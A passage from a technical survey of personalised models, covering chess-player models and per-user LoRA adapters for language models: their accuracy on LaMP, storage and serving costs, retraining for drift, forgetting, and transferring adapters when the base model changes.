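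A less drastic remedy is to use perplexity, which scores a model's probabilities rather than only its top move. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely moves that would leave a model equally uncertain. In the pawn example, it is lowest for a model that gives the two openings their true probabilities. Maia4All also had a lower perplexity than Maia-2, at 4.30 against 4.53 with 20 games. But calculating perplexity requires a reliable probability for every move, which a system that searches may not provide.

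Different ways of fitting a model can also capture different parts of a person's play. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, without using any of the games they had played against each other. The models then played one another, and Hanna compared the results with 1,609 real games between the same players. One method replaced the rating input with 128 numbers learned for each player, which mainly brought the shares of wins, draws and losses closer to the real ones. Another used 32 numbers per player to adjust the scores of five candidate moves, which mainly improved the choice of openings. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight learned identities to the eight players, the correct one matched the openings best. A single accuracy score for each model would not have shown this difference between the methods.

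### What each system keeps and who looked inside

As the fields developed, the part kept for each person shrank:

| System | Kept for each person | Interpretability studied |
|---|---|---|
| Personal speech models on phones (Tomanek and colleagues) | Three layers of the network | No |
| General speech model (Tobin and colleagues) | Nothing | No |
| Personal chess networks (McIlroy-Young and colleagues) | A complete network, about 10 million parameters | No, though the networks could identify players |
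| Maia-2 | Nothing beyond a rating | Yes, by rating |
| Maia4All | One embedding | Only a map of players' embeddings |
| Maia-3 | Nothing beyond a rating | Yes, by board square and by rating |

Researchers examined the general models most closely. Tang and colleagues studied Maia-2 with probes, simple linear models that predict a concept from a network's activations. The probes predicted an overall evaluation of the position more accurately at higher ratings. Their accuracy in detecting whether a player could capture the opponent's queen was about the same at every rating.

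Because Maia-3 represents squares separately, Monroe and colleagues can draw its attention on a chessboard. In one position, part of the attention from a white rook goes to important pieces and part to squares that a rook could reach. Together, the two parts single out a pinned black knight. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines how Maia-3's attention reorganises when only the rating changes and the weights stay fixed. This explains how the model represents stronger and weaker play, but not what distinguishes two players with the same rating.

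Maia4All's embeddings contain a little interpretable information about individual players. When Tang and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions, players lined up roughly by strength, with some spread around the line that may reflect style. Nobody has yet explained that spread in chess terms.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest learning about a player by comparing the predictions of the personal and general networks instead of their weights. If a player's own network gives a blunder a probability of 60 per cent and the general Maia gives it 10 per cent, the mistake is probably characteristic of that player. A coach could collect such positions as exercises without understanding either network. McIlroy-Young and colleagues showed that the personal networks predict blunders better than the general one, but they did not test whether practising those positions helps players improve.

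## Accuracy of language models with an adapter for each user

A personal language model has two kinds of general model to beat. One has learned the same task from many people, as in speech and chess. The other also receives the user's history in its prompt, which needs no training on that user. The usual test is LaMP, and the usual personal model is OPPU, short for "one PEFT per user". (PEFT, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA.)

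### Two stages of training

To tag films as a particular user would, a model first has to learn the 15 possible tags and how to answer with one of them. It can learn this from thousands of examples from other people. It then has to learn how this user tags films, which it can learn only from the user's own records.

OPPU trains a separate adapter for each purpose. In the first stage, Tan and colleagues train a task adapter on many users' records and merge it into the base model. The result is a general model that knows the task. In the second stage, they freeze this model and train a personal adapter on one user's history. Each past record is a training example, with the film's description as the question and the user's tag as the answer. Leaving out scaling constants, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PLUME*, write the result for one weight matrix as

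Wᵤ = W + BA + BᵤAᵤ

where BA is the same for everyone and BᵤAᵤ belongs to user u. Only the improvement from BᵤAᵤ is personalisation, so the fair comparison is with W + BA and not with the untuned model W.

### Adapters against retrieved history

Sui and colleagues compared OPPU with retrieval and with their own method, LINEUP, on six LaMP tasks. Every method used Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. The task training included no data from the test users, whose average history length ranged from 56 records for films to 960 for product ratings. The retrieval method added to the prompt the one past record that best matched the words of the new item.

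| Task | Untuned model | Task adapter | With retrieval | OPPU | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags (accuracy) | 0.032 | 0.470 | 0.552 | 0.619 | 0.645 |
| News categories (accuracy) | 0.355 | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.801 | 0.822 |
| Product ratings (average error in stars) | 1.342 | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| News headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.137 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Paper titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.156 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
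| Tweet paraphrases (ROUGE-1) | 0.131 | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

The task adapter produced most of the improvement over the untuned model on every task. For film tags, the untuned model scored below 0.067, the score expected from guessing randomly among 15 tags, so it probably often failed to answer with a valid tag.

OPPU clearly beat retrieval on film tags, but retrieval was better on news categories, and the two were almost level on tweets. Some of the other differences are based on few test items. The test used only 112 product reviews, so OPPU's lead over retrieval of 0.035 stars per review adds up to about four stars.

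Retrieving a single record also makes weak use of a user's history. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) put up to four records in the prompt. A task adapter with these records beat both the task adapter alone and the untuned model with retrieval on all seven tasks. The largest improvement was in citation identification, where the model decides which of two papers the user cited. Retrieval raised the task adapter's accuracy on this task from 0.536 to 0.716. More records do not always help, though. Li and colleagues found that three or four examples worked best for writing abstracts, but one or two for titles.

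### How much of an adapter is personal

As mentioned earlier, 32 directions found in some users' adapters capture more than half of the change that other users' adapters make. Sui and colleagues calculate this share from a user's change to one matrix, D = BᵤAᵤ:

coverage = ‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

Q contains the 32 directions, and ‖D‖², called the energy of D, is the sum of the squared entries of D. If D were the single column (3, 4) and Q the single direction (1, 0), the coverage would be 9/25, or 36 per cent.

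Adapters might share directions simply because they all learned the same task. To test this, Sui and colleagues pooled the users' training examples and randomly assigned them to pretend users, each with as many examples as a real user. They trained an adapter for each pretend user, found 32 directions in the same way, and tested these on the real users' adapters.

| Task | Coverage by directions from real users | Coverage by directions from pretend users |
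|---|---|---|
| Film tags | 54.1% | 37.7% |
| News categories | 62.1% | 41.1% |
| Paper titles | 67.9% | 53.6% |
| Tweet paraphrases | 62.0% | 46.2% |

The directions from pretend users covered between 66 and 79 per cent as much as those from real users, so most of the overlap does not depend on keeping each person's records together. The remaining 14 to 21 percentage points do depend on this, which suggests that people differ in ways that recur across the population. The overlap does not come from the task adapter, because only 2 to 4 per cent of a personal adapter's energy lay along the task adapter's output directions, and removing that part barely changed the coverage.

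Coverage depends on which directions an adapter uses, not on what it does along them, so the 54 to 68 per cent of an adapter that is covered may still be personal. For example, if one user's adapter adds (2, 0) and another's adds (−2, 0), the direction (1, 0) covers both completely, although the two changes are opposites. The uncovered part is not necessarily all personal either, because some of it may be noise from training on few records.

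They also tested whether the same directions help with all of a user's queries. For each query, they measured how strengthening each of eight shared directions would change the model's error, and ranked the directions by that change. On news categories, the rankings for two queries from the same user had an average correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.06 for queries from different users. On film tags, the figures were 0.15 and 0.01. Users have consistent tendencies, but differences between queries from the same user made up 61 per cent of the variation on news and 83 per cent on films.

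### Eight numbers per user

LINEUP shares 32 small adapters, called factors, among all users. It uses the user's history to shortlist 4 or 16 factors, and uses both the history and the current query to determine how to mix four of them. The user's eight numbers then control the shared corrections to the activations. LINEUP estimates these numbers from the history with a shared formula, then refines them with ten training steps on the user's records.

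Sui and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version | Film tags (accuracy) | Paper titles (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Task adapter only | 0.470 | 0.477 |
| Factors from a random shortlist | 0.497 | 0.492 |
| Factors chosen without the query | 0.585 | 0.523 |
| Factors chosen from history and query | 0.634 | 0.549 |
| The same, with eight numbers estimated from history | 0.639 | 0.555 |
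| The same, with eight numbers refined by training | 0.645 | 0.564 |

Fitting parameters to each user improved LINEUP only a little. Without those parameters, LINEUP is a general model that takes the user's history as input. This version achieved 94 per cent of the full system's improvement over the task adapter on film tags and 83 per cent on titles, and it beat OPPU on both tasks. Montero-Manso and Hyndman's global forecasting models use the past of each series as input in much the same way.

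LINEUP had the best average score on all six tasks, but its developers ran the tests and used only one base model. They tuned LINEUP's settings for each task on a separate set of users and ran the competing methods from their official code. Some of LINEUP's leads were small. On news categories, it scored 0.822 and a method called PerFit scored 0.818, a gap smaller than the variation between LINEUP's training runs. Its lead was clearer in a further test on abstracts, product reviews and longer pieces of writing, where it beat OPPU by 0.023 to 0.056 in ROUGE-1, but PerFit and the other recent methods were not included in that test.

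### Who gains from a personal adapter

Geyko and colleagues repeated OPPU's procedure with SmolLM3-3B, a model with three billion parameters. Both versions in the table below received one retrieved record, so the gain is how much the personal adapter improved on retrieval alone.

| Task | Queries per user | Task adapter | With personal adapter | Gain over all queries | Average gain per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
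| Film tags | 33 | 0.361 | 0.488 | 0.127 | 0.030 |
| News categories | 123 | 0.805 | 0.811 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| News headlines | 67 | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Citation identification | 1.2 | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Product ratings (error) | 1.1 | 0.223 | 0.205 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| Tweet paraphrases | 1.1 | 0.535 | 0.530 | −0.005 | −0.003 |
| Paper titles | 1.1 | 0.494 | 0.486 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

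Only film tagging improved by much, with a gain of 12.7 percentage points averaged over all queries but only 3.0 points averaged over users. The two averages differ because a few users had far more records than the rest. Each adapter was trained on a user's earlier records and tested on the latest ones, so a user with a long history tends to have both a better-trained adapter and more test queries.

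For example, suppose that nine users have 10 queries each and each gain 1 point, and that a tenth user has 210 queries and gains 17 points. The average gain per query is (90 × 1 + 210 × 17)/300 = 12.2 points, but the average gain per user is (9 × 1 + 17)/10 = 2.6 points. The real gains were similarly uneven. When Geyko and colleagues trained the adapters on a phone, the eight users with at least 100 past records gained 17 points on average, while the other 92 gained about 1.5.

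An operator can use the average over queries to work out how many more requests the system will get right, but the average over users is a better guide to what a new customer can expect. The film-tag accuracies reported for LINEUP and OPPU on Llama-2-7B cover the same number of users and queries and also count every query equally, so they too give the most weight to the users with the most queries.

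Further training on film tags might help regardless of whose records are used. To test this, Geyko and colleagues also trained each user's adapter on someone else's history. This produced a gain of 1.2 points averaged over all queries and 1.0 point averaged over users. When adapters were trained on the user's own history, therefore, almost all the gain averaged over queries was specific to the user, but about a third of the gain averaged over users was not.

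Training on an iPhone 17 Pro worked about as well as training on a server, with gains of 12.0 points over queries and 2.7 per user. The film histories had a median of 36 records and took a median of three minutes to train on. Training on one user's 405 product reviews took 1.74 hours and used 47 per cent of a full battery charge, and the battery ran out partway through training on a history of 987. Training also heated the phone, which slowed it to about half its initial speed, and pausing to let it cool made the run longer.

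An operator can shorten training by adapting only some layers. In a server test, adapters on the last 24 of the model's 36 layers kept 91 per cent of the film-tag gain measured over all queries, but only 66 per cent of the gain measured per user. On the phone, adapting only those layers raised training speed by 34 to 45 per cent.

### Short histories and overfitting

Most people have short histories, and a method that works well with hundreds of records may do harm with ten. Sui and colleagues tested this on news categories by giving each method only a user's earliest records. PerFit, which learns a small shift in the activations for each user, suffered most:

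| Method | 1 record | 8 records | 32 records | All (average 220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task adapter only | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Retrieval | 0.750 | 0.770 | 0.788 | 0.817 |
| OPPU | 0.793 | 0.793 | 0.793 | 0.801 |
| PerFit | 0.679 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.818 |
| LINEUP | 0.806 | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.822 |

With 32 records or fewer, PerFit was worse than no personalisation, probably because of overfitting. Retrieval also did harm when there were few records to retrieve. OPPU did no harm, but its accuracy was the same with 32 records as with one.

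On the headline task, OPPU's score rose from 0.186 to 0.215 after one record and reached only 0.216 with the full history. An adapter can't learn much about how somebody writes from one headline, so most of this gain may come from the extra training rather than from anything learned about the user. Training on another person's history, as in the smartphone study, would have tested this.

Li and colleagues argue that OPPU's adapters have too many parameters for the data each person supplies. At rank 64 on Mistral-7B, another model from 2023, a personal adapter has 168 million. Their method, PLUME, instead lets each user remix the directions in the task adapter:

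Wᵤ = W + BcᵤA + bᵤaᵤ

Here cᵤ is a small square matrix and bᵤaᵤ is a personal adapter of rank 4. Suppose A turns an input into the two numbers (3, 1). The task adapter alone passes these to B unchanged. If a user's cᵤ doubles the first number and sets the second to zero, B receives (6, 0).

PLUME has 7 per cent as many personal parameters as OPPU but came close to it on four of five writing tasks. On abstracts, for example, the ROUGE-1 scores were 0.417 and 0.415. PLUME did worse on headlines, scoring 0.215 against OPPU's 0.238. A still smaller version, which reuses one personal adapter across all layers, scored 0.243 on headlines. Li and colleagues designed this version after finding that an OPPU adapter makes very similar changes in different layers.

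Li and colleagues' evidence for overfitting comes from varying the rank of PLUME's personal adapter. Scores on abstracts peaked around rank 4 and then fell, while scores on titles were already high at rank 1 and gradually declined as the rank increased. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but they did not vary the length of the histories, and they had selected 200 users with plenty of records. Reducing the rank of OPPU's adapters made OPPU perform worse, so fewer personal parameters seem to help only when the shared parameters can compensate.

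The training method for the general model can also matter more than personalisation. In a repeat of the tests on Llama-2-7B, a general adapter trained with a method called LoRA-One scored 0.408 on abstracts, compared with 0.393 for OPPU and 0.396 for PLUME. But PLUME beat every general adapter on the other four tasks.

### Training on what a person has read

LaMP's histories consist of examples of the task, such as films and their tags. Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, used less direct data, the text of web pages that people had visited according to their Google search histories. They collected this text for 515 people in a German-language study and selected 150 of those people. For each one, they trained an adapter on a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to predict the next piece of text.

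The adapters learned something specific to each user. On a user's pages that were held back from training, that user's adapter raised the probability of the correct next piece of text by about 46 per cent on average. The same adapter raised it by about 31 per cent on other people's pages, so most of what it had learned, measured on the logarithmic scale of the training loss, was useful for anyone's pages.

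Wigbels and colleagues then tested whether the adapters made the model answer like the person. They compared its answers with those of 138 participants who had given usable answers to 36 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Guessing would match a participant's answer 25 per cent of the time. After a correction for the model's preference for certain phrases, its top answer matched 33.7 per cent of the time without an adapter and 32.9 per cent with one. The difference was not significant.

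Instead, the adapters made the model more knowledgeable, raising the share of questions it answered correctly by about 7 percentage points. They also made the model less likely to choose a participant's wrong answers. Retrieving passages from the person's pages added almost nothing. Wigbels and colleagues suggest that people may not remember much of what they look up online, so the adapter can contain knowledge that the person lacks. A tutor might benefit from such a model, but it imitates the person poorly.

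This kind of training can also damage general abilities. Wigbels and colleagues expected their models to become worse at following instructions, as earlier research had found, but they did not measure the loss with a general benchmark. When the adapted models had to answer with a letter from A to D, they did no better than chance, so the researchers scored the wording of each option instead. They give no comparable figure for the unadapted model in the letter format, so it is unclear how much of this failure the training caused.

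### No comparison with a frontier model

None of these four papers compares a small personal model with a current frontier model that receives the same history in its prompt. Their base models have between 0.6 billion and about 7 billion parameters, and the two largest date from 2023. Users therefore can't tell from these results whether to train a small model or paste old records into the best commercial model.

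A larger general model may be more accurate than a smaller personalised one, judging by the two sets of LaMP results, which can be loosely compared because both studies took their test users and queries from OPPU's procedure. Llama-2-7B with a task adapter and one retrieved record scored 0.552 on film tags, while the smaller SmolLM3-3B scored 0.488 with a personal adapter as well. The larger model also did better on news categories, headlines, titles and tweets, and worse only on product ratings. However, the two teams trained their task adapters separately, and Geyko and colleagues had compressed their model to four bits per weight.

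A proper test would give the frontier model the user's whole history instead of one record, which should be practical for film tags, where users average 56 records. The test would also have to use new data, because a frontier model may have been trained on LaMP's public answers. It should report the average gain per user as well as the gain over all queries.

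## Storing, serving and updating a collection of models

To keep personal adapters useful, the operator has to store them all, load the right one when a request arrives, retrain an adapter when its user changes and replace every adapter when the base model changes. A general model has only one set of weights to maintain.

### Storage

An OPPU adapter takes 8.39 MB, as calculated earlier. Sui and colleagues calculated the total storage for 1,024 users and compared it with that of methods that store less per person. One of these methods, P2P (Profile-to-PEFT), stores no personal adapters and instead uses a hypernetwork to generate one on demand from the user's history or profile.

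| Method | Shared parts | Kept for each user | Total for 1,024 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPPU | 12.58 MB | 8.39 MB | 8.60 GB |
| PerFit | 2.36 MB | 1.57 MB | 1.61 GB |
| P2P | 615 MB | nothing | 0.62 GB |
| LINEUP | 151 MB | 16 bytes | 0.15 GB |

The totals exclude the base model and the users' histories, which P2P and LINEUP need when a request comes in. The base model takes about 14 GB, more than all 1,024 OPPU adapters together. Because of its shared parts, LINEUP takes more space than OPPU for a handful of users, but it takes less for 17 or more. For a million users, OPPU would need 8.4 TB and LINEUP 167 MB.

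Many adapters are larger than OPPU's. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a 35 MB adapter for a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. Apple's guide for app developers, *Foundation Models adapter training*, gives a size of about 160 MB per adapter. At that size, 1,024 adapters would need 164 GB, and keeping the previous version of each one in case the new one is worse would double that. This is still a modest amount of disk space, but memory on the graphics processor that runs the model is scarcer.

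### Serving many adapters from one base model

A server can switch users by subtracting one person's BA from the base weights and adding the next person's, but this lets it serve only one user at a time. To use a graphics processor efficiently, the server has to batch requests from many users.

The usual solution is to leave the base weights alone and calculate the two parts of the output separately. For user u, a layer's output is

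Wx + BᵤAᵤx

The server calculates Wx for the whole batch in one operation, then calculates BᵤAᵤx for each request with that user's matrices and adds the result. Two systems from 2023, Punica and S-LoRA, established this way of serving adapters, and *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how current systems manage memory. The processor holds the base weights, some of the adapters and the intermediate results for every text in progress. When a request arrives, a scheduler checks whether its adapter is already in memory. If not, it loads the adapter or makes the request wait until there is room. Loading is easiest to overlap with other work at the start of a request, when the prompt's length is known and the server can fetch the adapter while it processes the previous batch. Loading is harder to plan once the model is generating text, because the length of each answer is unknown.

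A rank-8 adapter needs only about 0.4 per cent as many multiplications as the matrix it changes, but adapters slow the server much more than this. This is because the server has to fetch different matrices for each request and carry out many small multiplications, which graphics processors do inefficiently.

*LoRazor* (2026) found that vLLM, a common program for serving language models, produced less output per second as the number of different adapters in use rose from 4 to 128. Its method reduces the work by skipping some of the adapter calculations. With four adapters, it was 4 per cent faster than vLLM on a model with three billion parameters and 12 per cent faster on one with seven billion. With 128, it was 2.57 and 3.02 times as fast. Skipping calculations can change the answers, however, so an operator would have to check that the skipped parts are not the ones that personalise a user's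 model.

Smaller adapters also make it easier to serve many models from one graphics card. *Scute* (2026) serves two kinds, (IA)³ and VeRA, in which each customer has only a few vectors of their own. Each adapter takes a few megabytes, so those of 1,024 customers fit on one card, an RTX A6000. A LoRA adapter that matched VeRA's accuracy took 0.34 GB, so 1,024 of them would take about 348 GB. With the small adapters, the card could handle 1.5 times as many requests per second while starting each answer within a second and continuing it without long pauses. In another test, only 64 adapters could be in memory at once, and the server had to load the rest on request. Scute then produced 932 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 464 for the standard engine.

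An operator with several servers also has to decide which adapters to keep on each one. This is difficult partly because a few adapters in commercial services get much of the traffic. The system in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) moves adapters between servers according to each adapter's rank and how often people use it. It needed up to 50 per cent fewer graphics processors than other systems to meet the same speed targets, and delivered up to twice the throughput.

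Only its owner uses a personal adapter, so a server can't handle most requests by keeping a few popular adapters in memory. It can still avoid repeated loading if people send several messages in one sitting. Suppose a server has room for 500 adapters and 300 of its 10,000 users are active at once. Each user's first message loads their adapter, and later messages use the copy in memory. At 10 GB per second, loading takes less than 1 millisecond for an 8.39 MB adapter and 34 milliseconds for a 0.34 GB one. Serving personal adapters is therefore practical as long as they are small, but it reduces throughput.

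### What to record about each model

An adapter file contains matrices of numbers, and anyone who uses it later needs to know where they came from. The operator should keep at least this with each one:

| Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the base model | The operator may attach the adapter to different weights, or miss the date when a provider withdraws the base |
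| Parent model | The operator may leave out a task adapter that the personal adapter depends on |
| Training data, with dates | The operator cannot find the adapters that learned from a faulty record, or tell how old the evidence is |
| Training settings, including rank, scaling and prompt wording | Nobody can reproduce the adapter or be sure of applying it at the right strength |
| Test results, including individual answers | The operator cannot tell whether an update made things worse for this user |

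The parent matters because OPPU trains each personal adapter on top of a task adapter. Suppose one weight is 10 in the base model, the task adapter adds 3 and the personal adapter subtracts 1, giving a correct total of 12. If an operator attaches the personal adapter directly to the base model, the weight becomes 9, which is further from 12 than the original 10.

Records have to name the exact version of the base model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and 14 January 2027 for the August 2024 version. An operator who recorded only "GPT-4o" would not know which date applied.

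Individual answers are worth keeping because an average can hide changes. Suppose an old model and its replacement each answer 60 of 100 test questions correctly, but the replacement gets 9 of the original 60 wrong and 9 others right. Accuracy is the same, but the user will notice that 15 per cent of what used to work no longer does. Researchers call this share the negative flip rate. To calculate it, the operator needs the old model's answers or a working copy of that model.

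### When to retrain for drift

Drift makes old data misleading, so training on a person's entire history may no longer be the best choice. Take again the user who rates their stress, with noise of variance s² in each rating. Suppose that their true stress level now rises by g from each rating to the next. The average of the last n ratings lags behind the current level by g(n − 1)/2, so

expected squared error = s²/n + g²(n − 1)²/4

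The first term falls and the second rises as the operator uses more ratings. With s² = 16 and g = 0.1, the error is 3.24 with the last 5 ratings, 1.56 with the last 15 and 4.20 with the last 40. An operator who kept every rating would eventually do worse than one who used only the last five. If the user's stress were stable, 40 ratings would give an error of 0.4.

No such formula exists for a language adapter, but the operator can train separate versions on the last 50, 200 and 1,000 records and see which best predicts the newest ones. After a sudden change, such as a new job, the operator may need to drop older work emails at once but keep personal ones.

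It is harder to decide when to retrain a model, because one user provides few requests from which to judge whether its accuracy has fallen. If a model is normally right 60 per cent of the time, it will score 50 per cent or less on 50 requests about one time in ten, even if nothing has changed. With 10,000 users, a rule that retrained every model scoring that low would raise about 1,000 false alarms at each check.

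Comparing the personal model with the general model on the same requests removes some of this noise. If both do badly, the requests were probably harder than usual, but if only the personal model does, the person may have changed. Before replacing an adapter, the operator can train a candidate and use it only if it performs better than the old one on recent records that neither was trained on.

Alternatively, the operator can retrain every user's model on a schedule. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took an average of 20.44 seconds to train an OPPU adapter. At that speed, a weekly update for 10,000 users would take about 57 hours of computing. A company could afford this, but it would still have to test the results. A general model that reads the user's recent history in its prompt needs no retraining for this kind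 of drift, because new records are available as soon as the system saves them.

### New users

A new user has no history to train a model on. Apple advises app developers to collect 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one. Few people could supply that many examples of their own preferences, so a personal model has to rely on other people's data at first.

The simplest choice is to start everyone on the task adapter, which is already trained on other users' data. The operator can switch a user to a personal adapter once that adapter predicts the user's latest records better than the task adapter does. Users for whom personalisation never helps then stay on the task adapter. Methods with large shared parts can start personalising sooner. On the headline task, LINEUP scored 0.219 after one record from each user and 0.222 with their full histories, so the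 extra records added almost nothing. Like OPPU's score after one headline, LINEUP's one-record score probably reflects little of the user's own style.

### How new training erases old learning

Continuing to train the existing adapter on only the new records is the update that takes the least compute. This can damage what the adapter learned before, even if the new records don't contradict the old ones.

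Suppose that a model has two weights, w = (2, 0), and multiplies them by an input to get its answer. For the old input (1, 0), the answer is 2, which is correct. A new example then arrives with the input (1, 1) and the correct answer 0. The model currently gives 2. Ordinary training on this example changes both weights equally, because both inputs are 1, and stops at w = (1, −1). The new answer is now right:

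1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

But the answer to the old input has changed from 2 to 1. The weights (2, −2) would have fit both examples, but nothing in the training favoured them, because it no longer included the old example.

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. An operator can reduce it by mixing old examples with the new ones, which here would lead to (2, −2). The operator can also penalise large changes to the old weights, but if the penalty is too strong, the model will not learn the new example. Training a fresh adapter on old and new records together avoids the problem but takes more computing.

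The first and last of these remedies require the operator to keep people's old records. If the operator has deleted them, it can use the old model as a teacher, running it on a range of inputs and adding its answers to the new training data. The new model then learns the old model's mistakes too.

New training cannot erase anything in the shared model when each user has a personal adapter, because the base stays frozen, though it can still damage the adapter itself. A fully retrained personal model, such as the one Gwern proposes, lacks this protection.

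### When the base model changes

Updates to the base model affect every adapter at once. Chen and colleagues report that the model on Apple's devices changed at least three times between the middle of 2025 and June 2026. Apple told developers to train a separate adapter for each version of its training toolkit, and each toolkit version matched a range of operating system versions. It also advised them to design a standard evaluation for testing each adapter on each model version. An app with three adapters and users on two model versions would therefore need six training runs and six evaluations.

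Sometimes an old adapter cannot fit the new model. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, but its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24. Three-quarters of the new model's layers use a different kind of attention and lack some of the matrices that the old adapter changed. The vocabulary also grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000, with new token IDs, so even the models' outputs are difficult to compare directly.

An adapter can also stop working after an update to the base model that leaves every matrix the same shape. Suppose the old base model represented "the user wants a headline" by the activation x = (1, 0), and the adapter's row a = (1, 0) detects it, since a · x = 1. If further training has moved this feature to (0, 1), then a · x = 0 and the adapter does nothing. Worse, another feature may now lie along (1, 0) and trigger the adapter at the wrong time.

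Chen and colleagues measured this with film tags from LaMP. They trained adapters for 19 users on Qwen3-4B and copied them to a later version of the model with the same architecture. The adapters loaded without errors, but accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on average, and 18 of the 19 users were worse off. The updated models got 23 per cent of the previously correct answers wrong, but accuracy fell by less than that because they also corrected some earlier mistakes.

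Falling back on a new task adapter was worse still. In two upgrades from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, it lowered accuracy by 15.4 and 12.1 points compared with the old personal models. These 19 users had between 92 and 251 films each, so they stood to lose more accuracy than most people. Training new adapters on each user's labelled history, meaning the films and the tags the user chose, raised accuracy 2.4 and 2.3 points above the old personal models. But the phone or the operator has to keep all those records to do this after every upgrade.

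Replacing the base model also affects other personal designs, to different degrees. LINEUP's shared parts depend on the base model, so the operator would have to retrain them and then refit every user's eight numbers. A history or profile kept as text needs no conversion, though the new model may respond to it differently.

Providers can withdraw the models they host. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base models, normally after at least six months' notice. It recommends that customers test typical requests on both the old and the new model before switching, and says some may be able to keep using an old model by paying for dedicated capacity. Choosing a different provider can give a customer more time, but not permanent access. Microsoft offers fine-tuned deployments of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks longer than OpenAI.

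### Moving an adapter to a new base

Moving an adapter to an updated base model takes the least compute when the adapter is reused unchanged, as in a method called PortLLM. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B further on biomedical papers, then product reviews, computer science papers and news. After each stage they attached the same old adapter and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Accuracy with the adapter was always lower than on the original base, but still higher than with no adapter. The loss did not simply grow with each update, as accuracy among the four updated versions was highest after the last stage, the news training.

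Xu and colleagues use the old adapter as a starting point for a new one. If D is the change made by the old adapter and U is a compressed version of the change in the base model, the new adapter starts from

αU + βD

ReLoRA searches for good values of α and β, then trains the adapter further. It first penalises large departures from the starting point, then relaxes the penalty so that the adapter can improve.

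Accuracy depends heavily on the two weights. In a preliminary test on sorting messages by topic, setting both to 1 gave an accuracy of 35.6 per cent, while α = 0.6 and β = 1.9 gave 77.2 per cent. On MMLU, the best weights raised accuracy from 52.4 to 73.4 per cent. Both improvements came from giving the old adapter more weight and the base model's change less. Across the main experiments, ReLoRA reached the required accuracy up to 8.9 times faster than other methods and was up to 4.6 points more accurate. The adapters in these experiments were for tasks with plenty of data, not for individual people. The method also subtracts the old base weights from the new ones, so it works only when the two models have the same architecture.

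Other methods, such as LoRASuite, try to match the parts of two different architectures. LoRASuite converts the old adapter's matrices into new ones. Chen and colleagues tested its mapping on an upgrade from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, two Microsoft models with the same number of layers, and found that it performed poorly before any further training.

Trans-LoRA and Heirloom transfer behaviour rather than matrices, by training the new model to imitate the old one's answers. Trans-LoRA uses artificial examples for this training. Heirloom is for personal adapters on a phone that has kept a user's films but deleted their tags.

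Heirloom first runs the old personal model on up to 128 of these films and records a probability for each of the 15 possible tags. If the model's score for a tag is z, the tag's probability is

p(tag) = exp(z) / sum of exp(z) over all tags

With three tags and scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The phone then removes the old model from memory, loads the new one and trains a new adapter to give similar probabilities. As with the tiny student networks, the old model's probabilities carry more information than a single answer would. Training reduces KL(p, q), defined earlier for comparing chess moves, where p is the old model's tag probabilities and q is the new model's. This compares tags rather than tokens, so the two models can divide words differently. Headlines have no fixed list of answers, so the old model writes a headline and the new one trains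 on that text.

On film tags, Heirloom kept the accuracy that users had before the upgrade. Its average accuracy was within 1.7 points of retraining with the real tags on all three upgrades between model generations. A teacher model not trained on the user's data gave worse results, so the improvement came from the old personal model and not just from extra training on films. When the phone had kept no films, it could use 512 public descriptions or descriptions generated by the new model. These recovered much of the accuracy, but generally less than the user's own films did.

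Heirloom did less well on other tasks. The limit of 128 past inputs hurt its product ratings, and retraining with real headlines still worked better for headline writing. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on servers and used phones only to measure time, energy and memory. On a OnePlus 15, the transfer for a model with four billion parameters took 38 minutes and used 20 per cent of the battery. A user could run it overnight, although some versions without the user's own films took more than eight hours.

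Imitation cannot correct the old model's errors using the user's actual choices. If someone's taste had drifted since the last training run, Heirloom would transfer the outdated taste. Errors could also accumulate if an operator relied on it through several upgrades, because each adapter would be trained on the answers of a model that had itself learned by imitation.

### Generating adapters with a network

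P2P replaces separate training runs with one hypernetwork, a network that generates adapters. For each request, P2P combines a short summary of the user's preferences with past records that resemble the request, and turns this text into a list of numbers. The hypernetwork takes that list and codes for a layer and a matrix type, and outputs A and B for that place in the base model. In training, Tan and colleagues attach the generated matrices to the base model and adjust the hypernetwork so that the combined model predicts the user's later records.

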